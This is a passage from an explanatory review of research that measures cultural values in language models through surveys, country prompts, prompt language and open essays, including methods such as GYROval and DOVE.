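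For the models' version, the researchers randomly divided the countries among the five models, 13 to each, and had each model complete Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of its countries. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full six-dimension grouping at close to chance level. The match rose above 0.8 as more dimensions were added. Part of this rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions already uses five of the six in the full grouping.

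The human data showed much the same pattern, so this experiment does not reveal a fault specific to models. A country's individualism score does little to predict its masculinity score, and there is no reason to expect a model to be more predictable than the countries it imitates. But the result weakens studies that declare a model "aligned with" a country after testing one or two dimensions.

The clusters are also an indirect test of coherence. If GPT-4o answered for France and Claude for Germany, a difference between the two countries' answers could come from the models. A more direct test would measure how far one model's default answers are from each country on three dimensions, then check whether the closest countries are also closest on the other three.

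### Steering toward a country

The steering test used country prompting for 15 countries on the 180 survey questions. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from that country had chosen the answer. The other came from DSPy, optimization software that searched for a better prompt with worked examples, training on half of the questions and their human answers.

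Khan and colleagues divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with the handwritten prompt and 1.94 with the optimized one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. They conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model prompted to represent it.

A person may not meet that standard either. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals, so each country has to be represented by a summary such as an average, while a model picks a single option. Suppose 10 percent of a country strongly agree, 50 percent agree, 30 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree. On the 0-to-1 scale, a randomly chosen citizen is typically 0.27 from the national average. If 0.114 is roughly the distance between two countries, the citizen's ratio is about 2.3, which is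 worse than the models' ratio with the optimized prompt.

The figure of 6.14 is harder to believe. On the same assumption, the models would be about 0.7 from the national averages, whereas random answers would usually be 0.4 to 0.5 away. A model that fails to adopt a country's views should not do much worse than guessing. A mismatch in the direction of some answer scales could produce such a number.

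### Lives in different countries

Khan and colleagues also retested a result from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In the original experiment, GPT-4o had to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving certain numbers of people in different countries, by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers estimated from these choices how much the model valued each outcome, and concluded that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

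In the retest, GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

Adding one option removed the hierarchy, but this does not show that the hierarchy was random. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and interpreted this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forbids it. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which turns "always A" into an even split. Averaging also made their estimates better at predicting held-out choices. If GPT-4o had no leaning, averaging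 should have made the countries equal. It more likely has a leaning that breaks ties but does not show when it can decline to choose.

The ten-to-one ratio may exaggerate this leaning. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the value of saving N people from a country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, saving N₁ people from the first is worth as much as saving N₂ from the second when N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a). For a hypothetical difference b₂ − b₁ of 1.15, the ratio is about 10 if a is 0.5 and about 1.8 if a is 2. A high ratio can therefore mean that the model's answers strongly favor one country, or that they depend little on how many people are saved.

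Offering "No preference" together with unequal numbers would help decide between these readings. A model that values all lives equally should save five Americans over one Japanese person, and five Japanese people over one American. If it still chose "No preference", its neutrality would look more like a refusal to compare lives than a belief in their equality.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's valuations correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and several wordings of the question, but none of these versions offered a neutral option. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), five models made more than 1.2 million choices in five contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script, and their preferences shifted substantially between contexts.

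### How answers go together

A model whose average answers match a country's may still combine answers in ways that the country's people do not. For example, a survey might use ten-point scales to ask how important God is and how justifiable abortion is. In an invented country, half the people answer 9 and 2, and the other half answer 3 and 8. A model answers 9 and 8 in half of its runs, and 3 and 2 in the rest. The country and the model have the same averages, 6 and 5, and give each answer equally often. But the correlation between the two answers is −1 in the country, where the more religious people are less accepting of abortion, and +1 in the model's runs.

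Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to detect such mismatches. It calculates the correlation r between every two questions, across respondents for a country and across separate conversations for a model, and then compares the two sets:

D = √ Σᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ(model) − rᵢⱼ(people))²

In the example, the correlations differ by 2 and the sum counts the pair twice, so D is √8, or about 2.83. The published values are below this even though they cover 143 questions, so they appear to be rescaled and are best compared only with one another. The values between countries range from 0.64 for Germany and China to 0.95 for the United States and Iran.

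Libovický asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the questions, with and without reasoning before each answer, and with greedy decoding and sampling. The table compares their English answers with American ones. The first four columns give the mean squared difference between average answers. For comparison, this difference is 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries.

| Model | Greedy | Greedy, reasoning | Sampled | Sampled, reasoning | D, sampled | D, sampled, reasoning |
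|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 2.13 | 1.25 |

With sampling and reasoning, Mistral's averages differed from American ones by 0.022, as much as British averages differ from Czech ones. Its self-correlation distance was 1.62, much larger than the distance between any two countries in the study, and reasoning had increased it. A researcher who compared only averages would have picked this setup as the best.

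Sampling gave a better match than greedy decoding for every model, with or without reasoning. Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging, since the average of many samples can fall between two options, as a national average does, while a greedy answer cannot. Reasoning had less consistent effects. With sampling, it improved the averages of three models but doubled EuroLLM's error.

The paper concludes that models' answers are more rigidly linked to each other than people's are, and that they are always further from human patterns than countries are from each other. However, the appendix includes a few exceptions where the distance between Llama or Qwen and China falls within the range of distances between countries. The lowest is 0.89.

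A large D doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values are incoherent. The correlations in Americans' answers exist because Americans differ from one another. If one devout American answered the questionnaire 100 times, the small variations between attempts need not follow the pattern of the whole population. The self-correlation distance is therefore a good test of whether a model can simulate a population, but a weaker test of whether it holds a consistent view. The procedure may also create correlations, because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could imitate its earlier answers.

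### People's answers shift too

Survey researchers have long known that the order of the options, the length of the scale and the presence of a middle option affect people's answers. Khan and colleagues based several of their changes on this research. A model whose answers change when the options are reversed may therefore be no less coherent than a person, and the spread between countries is the wrong standard for judging whether it is less coherent.

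A better yardstick would be a survey in which a random half of the respondents in each country see the list reversed. Researchers could then calculate the same shift for people and models on the same questions. A shift of 0.15 in a model's average would suggest that the model is unstable if national averages moved by only 0.02, but that the question is at fault if they also moved by 0.15. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an average shift of about 0.20 for versions of one small model and cites research that generally finds modest order effects in people, but the two results come from different questions.

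The nearest thing to a matched comparison concerns personality rather than culture. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 chat models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. It mixes ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". If F and R are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds and m is the middle of the scale, then

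trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a five-point scale, a worrier might average 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. Bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models.

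These percentages depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait itself. If training gives all chat models a similar calm and agreeable manner, even a small bias will account for most of the remaining differences between their answers. The ten commercial models had typical biases between one and two times the human median, so they differed from people less than the percentages suggest. Still, the study shows how a questionnaire can make answers look coherent. Models appeared most consistent on scales with few reversed items, where always leaning toward one end looks the same as having a stable trait.

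### A test built for stability: GYROval

GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, tests robustness by checking whether the ranking of models stays the same across situations, even though their scores are expected to change. Each of its 224 short scenarios offers two legitimate courses of action. Half contrast obedient with emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, and the other half contrast sacred with secular values. The scenarios cover seven themes, including family and work, and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging what someone else did. A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side.

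The researchers ranked 20 models separately within each role and theme. Eleven also answered the scenarios in a Russian translation, and again in English at the temperature their developers recommend instead of 0. The table gives the average correlation between rankings. Each role and theme has its own scenarios, so correlations between roles or between themes would be below 1 even if the models were perfectly stable. The researchers estimated a ceiling for these correlations by shuffling scenarios between roles or themes.

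| What changes | Emancipative | Ceiling | Secular | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.653 | 0.798 | 0.347 | 0.559 |
| Theme | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.413 | 0.436 |
| Language | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Temperature | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

All the rankings agreed more than chance would explain, and those for language and temperature agreed closely. Reasoning also made little difference, since the five models tested with it made the same choice 90 to 97 percent of the time. These results are much more stable than Libovický's, probably in part because the models are newer and mostly larger, and because a choice between two options leaves less room for small changes than a ten-point scale.

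The role made the most difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, but T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale. Average scores rose from 0.573 when models acted as agents to 0.797 when they judged other people. Didenko and colleagues describe sensitivity to the role as a property of each model, but some of it may come from the scenarios, which also change with the role. Using the same scenario in all four roles would separate the two effects.

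A ranking of models could be stable for reasons other than their values. A model that consistently prefers the second option would keep a high rank in every role, theme and language, because second options nearly always count toward the score. This bias would make GYROval look more reliable, and only a run with the options reversed could detect it. The researchers plan such a run for some of the models. They also used a single prompt template, so their results do not address Khan and colleagues' objection about format.

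No people have answered the scenarios either, so GYROval cannot place a model near a country, and Didenko and colleagues decline to do so. GYROval can support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses emancipative options more often than GPT-5, at least with this prompt and option order, but Didenko and colleagues advise against interpreting small differences in the middle of the ranking.

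## Changing the language or naming a country

When Didenko and colleagues translated GYROval into Russian, the ranking of the models hardly changed. The answers could still have shifted, since the ranking stays the same if every model's answers shift by the same amount. To measure shifts in the answers themselves, researchers keep the model and the question fixed and vary only the prompt language, the country named in the prompt, or both.

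Suppose a model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

| Prompt language | No country named | Turkey named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 4 |
| Turkish | 7 | 4 |

Switching from English to Turkish lowers the rating by 1 when the prompt names no country, but doesn't change it when the prompt names Turkey. Naming Turkey lowers the rating by 4 in English and by 3 in Turkish. A researcher who compared only the English prompt that names no country with the Turkish prompt that names Turkey would see a drop of 4 and could not tell which change caused it. Running all four prompts shows that naming the country accounts for most of the drop. It also shows that the two effects overlap, because independent effects would have lowered the rating by 5, to 3.

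### Ten models in eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) used this design with 24 Hofstede questions, 39 WVS items and ten chat models from American, European and Chinese developers. Each of the 11 languages stands for one country, such as Persian for Iran, except Arabic in the Hofstede data, which combine the Arab countries. With 12 runs per combination, the dataset has 332,640 responses, collected between November 2024 and April 2025. Newer versions have since replaced tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

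When prompts specified no point of view, models sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes rated it not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. The researchers therefore excluded these prompts from most of the analysis and used "reply from the perspective of a human" as the condition without a country. This means the language effects below are changes in how a model answers for people in general, which may differ from how it answers by default.

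The coefficient of variation measures how much answers varied across the 11 countries. It is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean, which makes questions with different scales comparable. The table gives this coefficient averaged over questions and models.

| Survey | People | Language only | Country named, in English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
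| Hofstede | no data | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Changing the language thus moved the answers about as much as naming a country did. But much less of that movement followed the real differences between countries. For each Hofstede dimension, the researchers correlated a model's scores for the 11 countries with the published scores. These are the averages over the ten models for four of the six dimensions:

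| Dimension | Language only | Country named, in English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

With 11 countries, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 percent level. For individualism, the correlation exceeds that threshold for nine of the ten models when the prompt names the country in English, but for only four when just the language changes.

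Using the local language as well as the country's name made the answers vary more but worsened the match on all four dimensions. The language must have added a good deal of variation that has little to do with how these countries differ. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that, across both surveys, the combination works no better than naming the country in English.

Whether the prompt's language was changed or a country was named, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the developer was based. These four publics also resemble one another in the WVS data, so a model close to one will tend to be close to the others. The pattern is clearest on social tolerance. People's ratings of homosexuality differ greatly between countries, with a coefficient of 0.59. The models' coefficient was 0.10 when only the language changed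 and 0.29 when the English prompt named a country, because they rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings.

### Does a better command of the language help?

The earlier GlobalOpinionQA experiment also found that translating the prompts did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. This may be because the model wasn't good enough at Russian or Turkish. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese whether models with better language skills match the local population more closely.

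Their prompts asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write out the replies. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to who these people were. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each reply as for, against or neither. The model's score for a topic was the share of replies in favor, excluding those labeled neither. The researchers then checked how closely the model's ranking of the topics matched the survey respondents' ranking.

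In Google's Gemma models, better scores on language tests were associated with closer alignment in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, the relationship outside English was negative or not significant. Each family has only three models, so each trend rests on three levels of skill, no matter how many replies the researchers collected. The results are enough to doubt a general rule that better language skills bring closer alignment, but not to establish how the two are related within either family.

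A better predictor was self-consistency, the correlation between a model's scores when it answers about the same topics again. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Noise in two sets of scores limits how strongly they can correlate:

highest expected correlation ≈ √(consistency of model × consistency of survey)

Resampled survey answers had a consistency of 0.66 to 0.84, and the models' answers were less consistent. In a hypothetical case where a model's consistency is 0.4 and a survey's is 0.8, the measured alignment between them could be at most 0.57. If a new version of the model raised its consistency to 0.7, that limit would rise to 0.75, and the model could appear better aligned only because its answers were more consistent.

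The comparison also distinguishes poorly between populations. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that ranks topics as Danes do will usually rank them much as Americans do too.

### Country prompts on newer models

For *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used seven languages and 13 countries, and compared three ways of naming a country: they told the model that the user was from there, told it to answer as if it were from there, or asked it how someone from there would answer. In a fourth prompt, they changed only the language.

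Their measure of improvement is

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's English answer with no country named, R is its answer to the new prompt, and H is the distribution of human answers. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. A positive result means that the new prompt brought the model's answer closer to the population's answers.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
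|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers about half as far as asking for a prediction did, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the local population's answers. This agrees with the results for older models.

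Most of the distance remained even with the best prompts. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its average distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The distance could not have fallen to zero because the researchers compared a single answer with a country's distribution of answers. If 60 percent of a country answer yes and 40 percent no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away. Asking the model for percentages would remove this limit.

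The country prompts were in the local language, so the language and the country name changed together except for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, where everything was in English. Kenya was among the countries with consistently high gains, which suggests that naming the country can help even when the language doesn't change. For GPT-5.4, the gains were only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, perhaps because its starting answers needed less adjustment.

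Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, varied the language and the country separately. Stating the country shifted how individualist or collectivist three models' answers were by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. When the country was already stated, using the native language moved Claude further toward collectivism and Gemini toward personal autonomy. Researchers therefore can't assume that a language has the same cultural effect on every model.

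*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crossed four societies with four languages. Using local languages made the models distinguish more strongly between societies, but the match with surveyed differences improved in only two of the four models.

### When the model writes freely

The language of a question can change what a free-text answer is about, an effect that rating scales miss. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, gave eight models 1,320 questions in 24 languages. One question asks what values shape family life "in region/place", and the prompt told the model to choose the place. A judge model identified the countries in each reply, with 98 percent accuracy on a test sample.

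Most of the models' choices were countries where the prompt language is official, with shares ranging from 43 percent for Command-R to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and Gemini chose both equally often. When prompted in English, the models chose countries where English is an official language only 31 percent of the time, and they mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 questions.

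When a prompt forces a model to name a country as an example of family life, the model may pick Japan because Japanese culture is well known and easy to describe. The answer therefore shows which countries come up most readily, not whether the model endorses Japanese family values. This is different from finding that a model's survey answers resemble those of Japanese respondents.

The preference seems to arise largely after pretraining. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions in English. They report that tuning made the spread of countries less even in every case, but their figures show that it became slightly more even for Gemma 2 9B. In the OLMo models, for which intermediate versions exist, the largest change came with the first stage of fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

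The language of a question can also affect which country's laws a model assumes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that questions in Chinese that named no country reliably drew answers based on China's institutions, while answers to English questions were less tied to one country. If a model gives different advice on divorce in the two languages, it may be describing two legal systems without expressing a view on either.

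Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines language differences in actual use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided about equally among three models and 20 languages. Claude itself labeled which of 339 values its responses expressed. The researchers then used the values that tended to occur together to reduce the set to four axes, such as warmth against rigor.

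Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite phrases, humor and praise for the user's ideas. It leaned most toward rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic notes that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality.

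These values concern how Claude behaves in a conversation, so they are weak evidence of the positions it would take on abortion or immigration. The four axes also capture only 15 percent of the variation in the labels. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026), a news report on the study, quotes Anthropic's caution that the results do not "imply that Claude intrinsically holds values".

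The design is weaker than a controlled experiment in one respect, because the researchers didn't give Claude the same request in two languages. They adjusted for the task, the topic and users' expressed values, but Hindi and Russian speakers on the service may differ in other ways, such as age or profession. The labeling may also depend on the language. If Arabic has more conventional courtesies than English, Claude could label them as warmth even when an Arabic reader would find them unremarkable.

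*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) checks for this problem by translating answers into other languages before a judge model scores them. If an answer written in Hindi gets one score in Hindi and another in English translation, the difference comes from the judge or the translation. If answers written in Hindi and Russian still get different scores when the judge reads both in English, the difference is more likely to be in the answers.

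### What else changes with the language

Even the survey organizers' own translations can change the meaning of a question. Respondents to the English WVS are asked whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that the German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. The Arabic wording covers a married person's affair and an engaged couple's sexual relationship, even if neither is casual.

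The researchers kept these official translations, which suit comparisons between a model and people who answered the same wording. A closer translation would be better for comparing a model's German and Arabic answers. Native speakers checked the other translations, but only the English prompts that name a country avoid translation differences entirely, because they are identical apart from the nationality.

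Missing answers are another difficulty. When only the language changed, GPT-4 gave usable answers to 92 percent of the prompts in Japanese but only 36 percent of those in Persian. Across the whole study, questions about national pride and abortion got the fewest usable answers. The Persian average may therefore cover an easier set of questions, which could account for part of the apparent language effect. Refusals also varied by language in CIVICS.

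Missing answers can change which model appears better aligned. Gemini has the highest score in Wedgwood and colleagues' table, but it gave usable answers to only 79.0 percent of the prediction prompts, compared with 96.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Most of its refusals were in Arabic, with fewer in Russian and Hindi. If every missing answer counts as no improvement, Gemini's score falls to about 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered in every language.

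Many languages are spoken in more than one country. Danish is a fairly good stand-in for Denmark, but a prompt in Portuguese could come from Brazil or Portugal, whose values differ. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers with the values of each country separately and with those of all the language's speakers together. If they only pooled speakers by population, the Portuguese standard would be mostly Brazilian, and a model that matched Portugal could look misaligned.

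Naming the country does not always solve this. Wedgwood and colleagues compare each model answer with the answers of people interviewed in the prompt's language. The French prompt names Canada, but the human figures include only Canadians interviewed in French. A model that correctly predicted overall Canadian opinion would lose points wherever French speakers differ from other Canadians.

### A value or knowledge of a stereotype?

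If naming Turkey lowers a model's rating of abortion from 8 to 4, the model has followed an instruction to answer for someone else, not adopted a stricter view. The newer results support this reading, since three of the four models matched the population best when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction. But a prompt that states the user's country doesn't ask the model to answer for anyone else, so a shift there suggests that the model adapts its answers to the person it is talking to.

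It is harder to tell whether a prediction rests on accurate knowledge or a stereotype, because a stereotype can be right about the average. Some of the text relied on crude stereotypes. Gemini, asked to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, described organizing bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". But a model could write such things and still choose the right number on a scale.

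*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) proposes a more telling test. If a model relies on a single expectation about each country, naming the country should cause one large change in its answers, and further details about the person should change them little. Giving a respondent the wrong country should also make the model's answers match the respondent's less closely. The study concludes from European Social Survey data that models rely on such country-level assumptions.

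Country prompts helped most on religion, where national differences are widely known, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust among respondents in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned what people commonly write about a country, although the survey answers on trust may also have problems.

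A model can exaggerate a well-known difference between societies and still understate many ordinary ones, so stereotyping need not mean exaggeration overall. In the GlobalOpinionQA example, naming Russia pushed the model's disapproval of unmarried sex far beyond the Russian figure. But all the models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* predicted smaller differences in everyday norms between societies than the survey found.

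Models also contain information about countries that they don't use unless a prompt calls for it. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's pattern when asked whether men or women usually do a job there, but favor men when they generate media in the local language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that models often give English-centered answers in other languages even though they have the local knowledge.

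The measured advantage of English-speaking countries depends on the answer format. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how well models match documented behavior in five English-speaking countries and 70 others. Without supporting evidence in the prompt, the English-speaking countries had an advantage of 22 to 26 percentage points when the models wrote freely. When the models chose from listed options, the difference ranged from 11 points in those countries' favor to 1 point against them. A model can therefore recognize a local custom on a multiple-choice test but still give the custom of an English-speaking country when a user asks an open question.

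Even the models' default answers may partly reflect a stereotype. When the prompts about everyday norms named no society, the models' ratings were closer to their own predictions for the United States than to the norms Americans reported.

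## Comparing essays by models and by people: DOVE

Survey questions name the value they ask about, so a model may rate family as very important in a survey but never mention it when writing about a good life. Longer texts can show which values a model brings up without being asked about them, but researchers then need a way to turn thousands of texts into numbers.

### A jury with fixed dimensions

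An earlier study, *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared four American and four Chinese models on the nine dimensions of GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that surveyed 17,370 people in 62 societies. Each model answered 100 open prompts per dimension, 10 written by people and 90 by GPT-4. One prompt asks whether to base employees' bonuses on merit or give everyone in the same role the same amount, and why.

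CIVICS had used a single judge model. LLM-GLOBE has a jury of four, which rate each answer from 1 to 7 using a rubric. People also rated 216 answers, and the researchers used 144 of them to fit a formula that predicts the human rating:

score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude 3 Opus + 0.014 × Qwen-72B − 0.016 × Ernie 4.0 − 0.372 × L + constant

L is 1 for an answer in Chinese and 0 for one in English. On the other 72 answers, the formula was off by 0.64 points on average and explained 88 percent of the variation in the human ratings. That is a good result, but the formula gives the two Chinese jurors almost no weight, so the jury is effectively two American models. This doesn't necessarily mean the Chinese jurors judged badly, since a regression can give little weight to jurors who mostly agree with the others.

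The language term matters more for the results. It lowers the score of every Chinese-language answer by 0.372 points on all nine dimensions, and the Chinese models answered in Chinese. On assertiveness, the American models averaged 4.29 and the Chinese models 3.94, a significant difference but slightly smaller than the adjustment. The adjustment may be right, but it is based on roughly eight Chinese-language answers per dimension.

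Karinshak and colleagues also gave the models GLOBE's own rating questions, and concluded that open answers represent cultural values far more accurately, partly because the ratings looked implausible. American models averaged 2.35 on performance orientation, while Americans had scored 6.14. However, the example prompt defines 1 as "strongly agree" and 7 as "strongly disagree", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. If the researchers did not reverse it, the models' score should have been about 5.65, which would weaken the case against rating questions.

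Each prompt presents the choice that its dimension concerns. Even perfect scores from the jury would therefore show how strongly a model favors merit pay, but not whether it would have mentioned merit if the prompt hadn't raised it.

### From essays to a codebook

DOVE, the method presented in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026), uses neither fixed dimensions nor ready-made choices. The researchers collected 15,213 texts written by people: 7,277 from the United States, 4,951 from China, 1,662 from Japan and 1,323 from South Korea. Most come from blogs, forums and question-and-answer sites. A language model inferred a topic for each text, and the researchers kept the 824 topics that had at least one text from every country. The models being tested then write a piece on each topic, such as the role of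 money in people's lives.

GPT-5.2 reads each text, summarizes the author's final stance and lists the values the author endorses in one sentence each. In an American blog post about death and the afterlife, it found four values, including "Supports personal self-determination in what to believe."

An embedding model then converts each sentence to a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software groups sentences with similar vectors, and GPT-5.2 names each group. These names are the value codes that make up the codebook. The first version had 1,309 codes, including near duplicates such as "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety".

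To find out whether the codes preserve enough of an essay's content, GPT-4.1 nano writes a new version of the essay from only its topic and codes. The best codebook has the lowest value of

average rewriting error − β₁ × H(codes within an essay) + β₂ × H(codes over all essays)

H is entropy, which here rises as the weight spreads over more codes. The formula favors codes from which the model can reconstruct the essays, and it favors giving each essay several codes while using few overall. In each round, the software splits overused codes that give poor reconstructions and merges rare codes with their nearest neighbors. For example, it split "Curious Openness" into "Intellectual Curiosity" and "Intellectual Openness", and merged "Altruistic Helping" and "Selfless Service" into "Prosocial Service". After four rounds, 213 codes remained.

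With the codebook fixed, each value sentence divides its weight among the codes according to similarity. If v₁ … vₘ are the vectors of an essay's sentences and cₖ is the vector of code k, the code's share of the essay is

q(k) = (1/m) Σⱼ exp(sim(vⱼ, cₖ) / σ²) / Σₗ exp(sim(vⱼ, cₗ) / σ²)

Here σ controls how widely a sentence's weight is spread across the codes. The blog post about death received 29 percent "Personal Freedom", 24 percent "Embracing Uncertainty", 15 percent "Time Autonomy" and 12 percent "Open-Mindedness", plus smaller shares of other codes. None of its four value sentences is about time, so "Time Autonomy" probably appears because of similar wording. Averaging over all essays gives one distribution for each country and one for each model.

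### The cost of moving weight between values

Suppose a codebook has only three codes, with these invented shares:

| Code | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family harmony | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Filial devotion | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Personal freedom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models place 0.2 too little weight on family harmony. Model A places that weight on filial devotion, a closely related value, and model B places it on personal freedom. The total variation distance is 0.2 for both because it ignores how closely two codes are related, as does the Jensen-Shannon similarity used with GlobalOpinionQA.

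Optimal transport takes this into account by multiplying the weight moved by the distance it moves. If the distance is 0.2 between the two family codes and 0.9 between family harmony and personal freedom, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for model A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for model B. With 213 codes, there are many ways to turn one distribution into the other, and the gap is the smallest possible total of weight times distance.

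DOVE uses an unbalanced version, which can leave some weight unmatched in return for a penalty. A few odd essays about a value that no model mentions then have less influence on the result. The full formula is

gap = min over π of [ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼπᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ(log πᵢⱼ − 1) + γ KL(r ‖ a) + γ KL(s ‖ b) ]

πᵢⱼ is the weight moved from code i to code j, and Dᵢⱼ is the cost per unit. The ε term smooths the plan, which makes it easier to compute. a and b are the human and model distributions, while r and s are the totals that the plan takes from each human code and delivers to each model code. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the plan moves exactly the right amounts, and γ sets the size of the penalty. After a correction for the smoothing, Lee and colleagues convert the gap to a score of 10 × (0.1 − gap) and report it as a percentage. A gap of 0.041 becomes 59, for example.

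The cost Dᵢⱼ is the distance in meaning between two codes multiplied by one minus their overlap, where overlap measures how much the codes occur together in a country's essays. Two codes with a distance of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.6 have a cost of 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Because overlap depends on each country's own essays, scores for Korea and the United States are not quite on the same scale.

Lee and colleagues want the measure to capture diversity within a country, but they average the essays before comparing them. If half of a country's writers mention only family and the other half only freedom, a model that gives the two equal space in every essay has the same average as the country. The measured gap is then zero, even though none of the country's writers write that way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation treats each country as a single unit.

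### DOVE against five other benchmarks

Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models with 7 to 22 billion parameters, three from each of the four countries. They compared DOVE with World Values Survey questions, GlobalOpinionQA, CDEval, NormAd and NaVAB. In CDEval, models choose between options based on Hofstede's dimensions. In NormAd, they judge whether behavior is acceptable in a given culture. NaVAB tests whether they agree with value statements attributed to people and organizations in each country.

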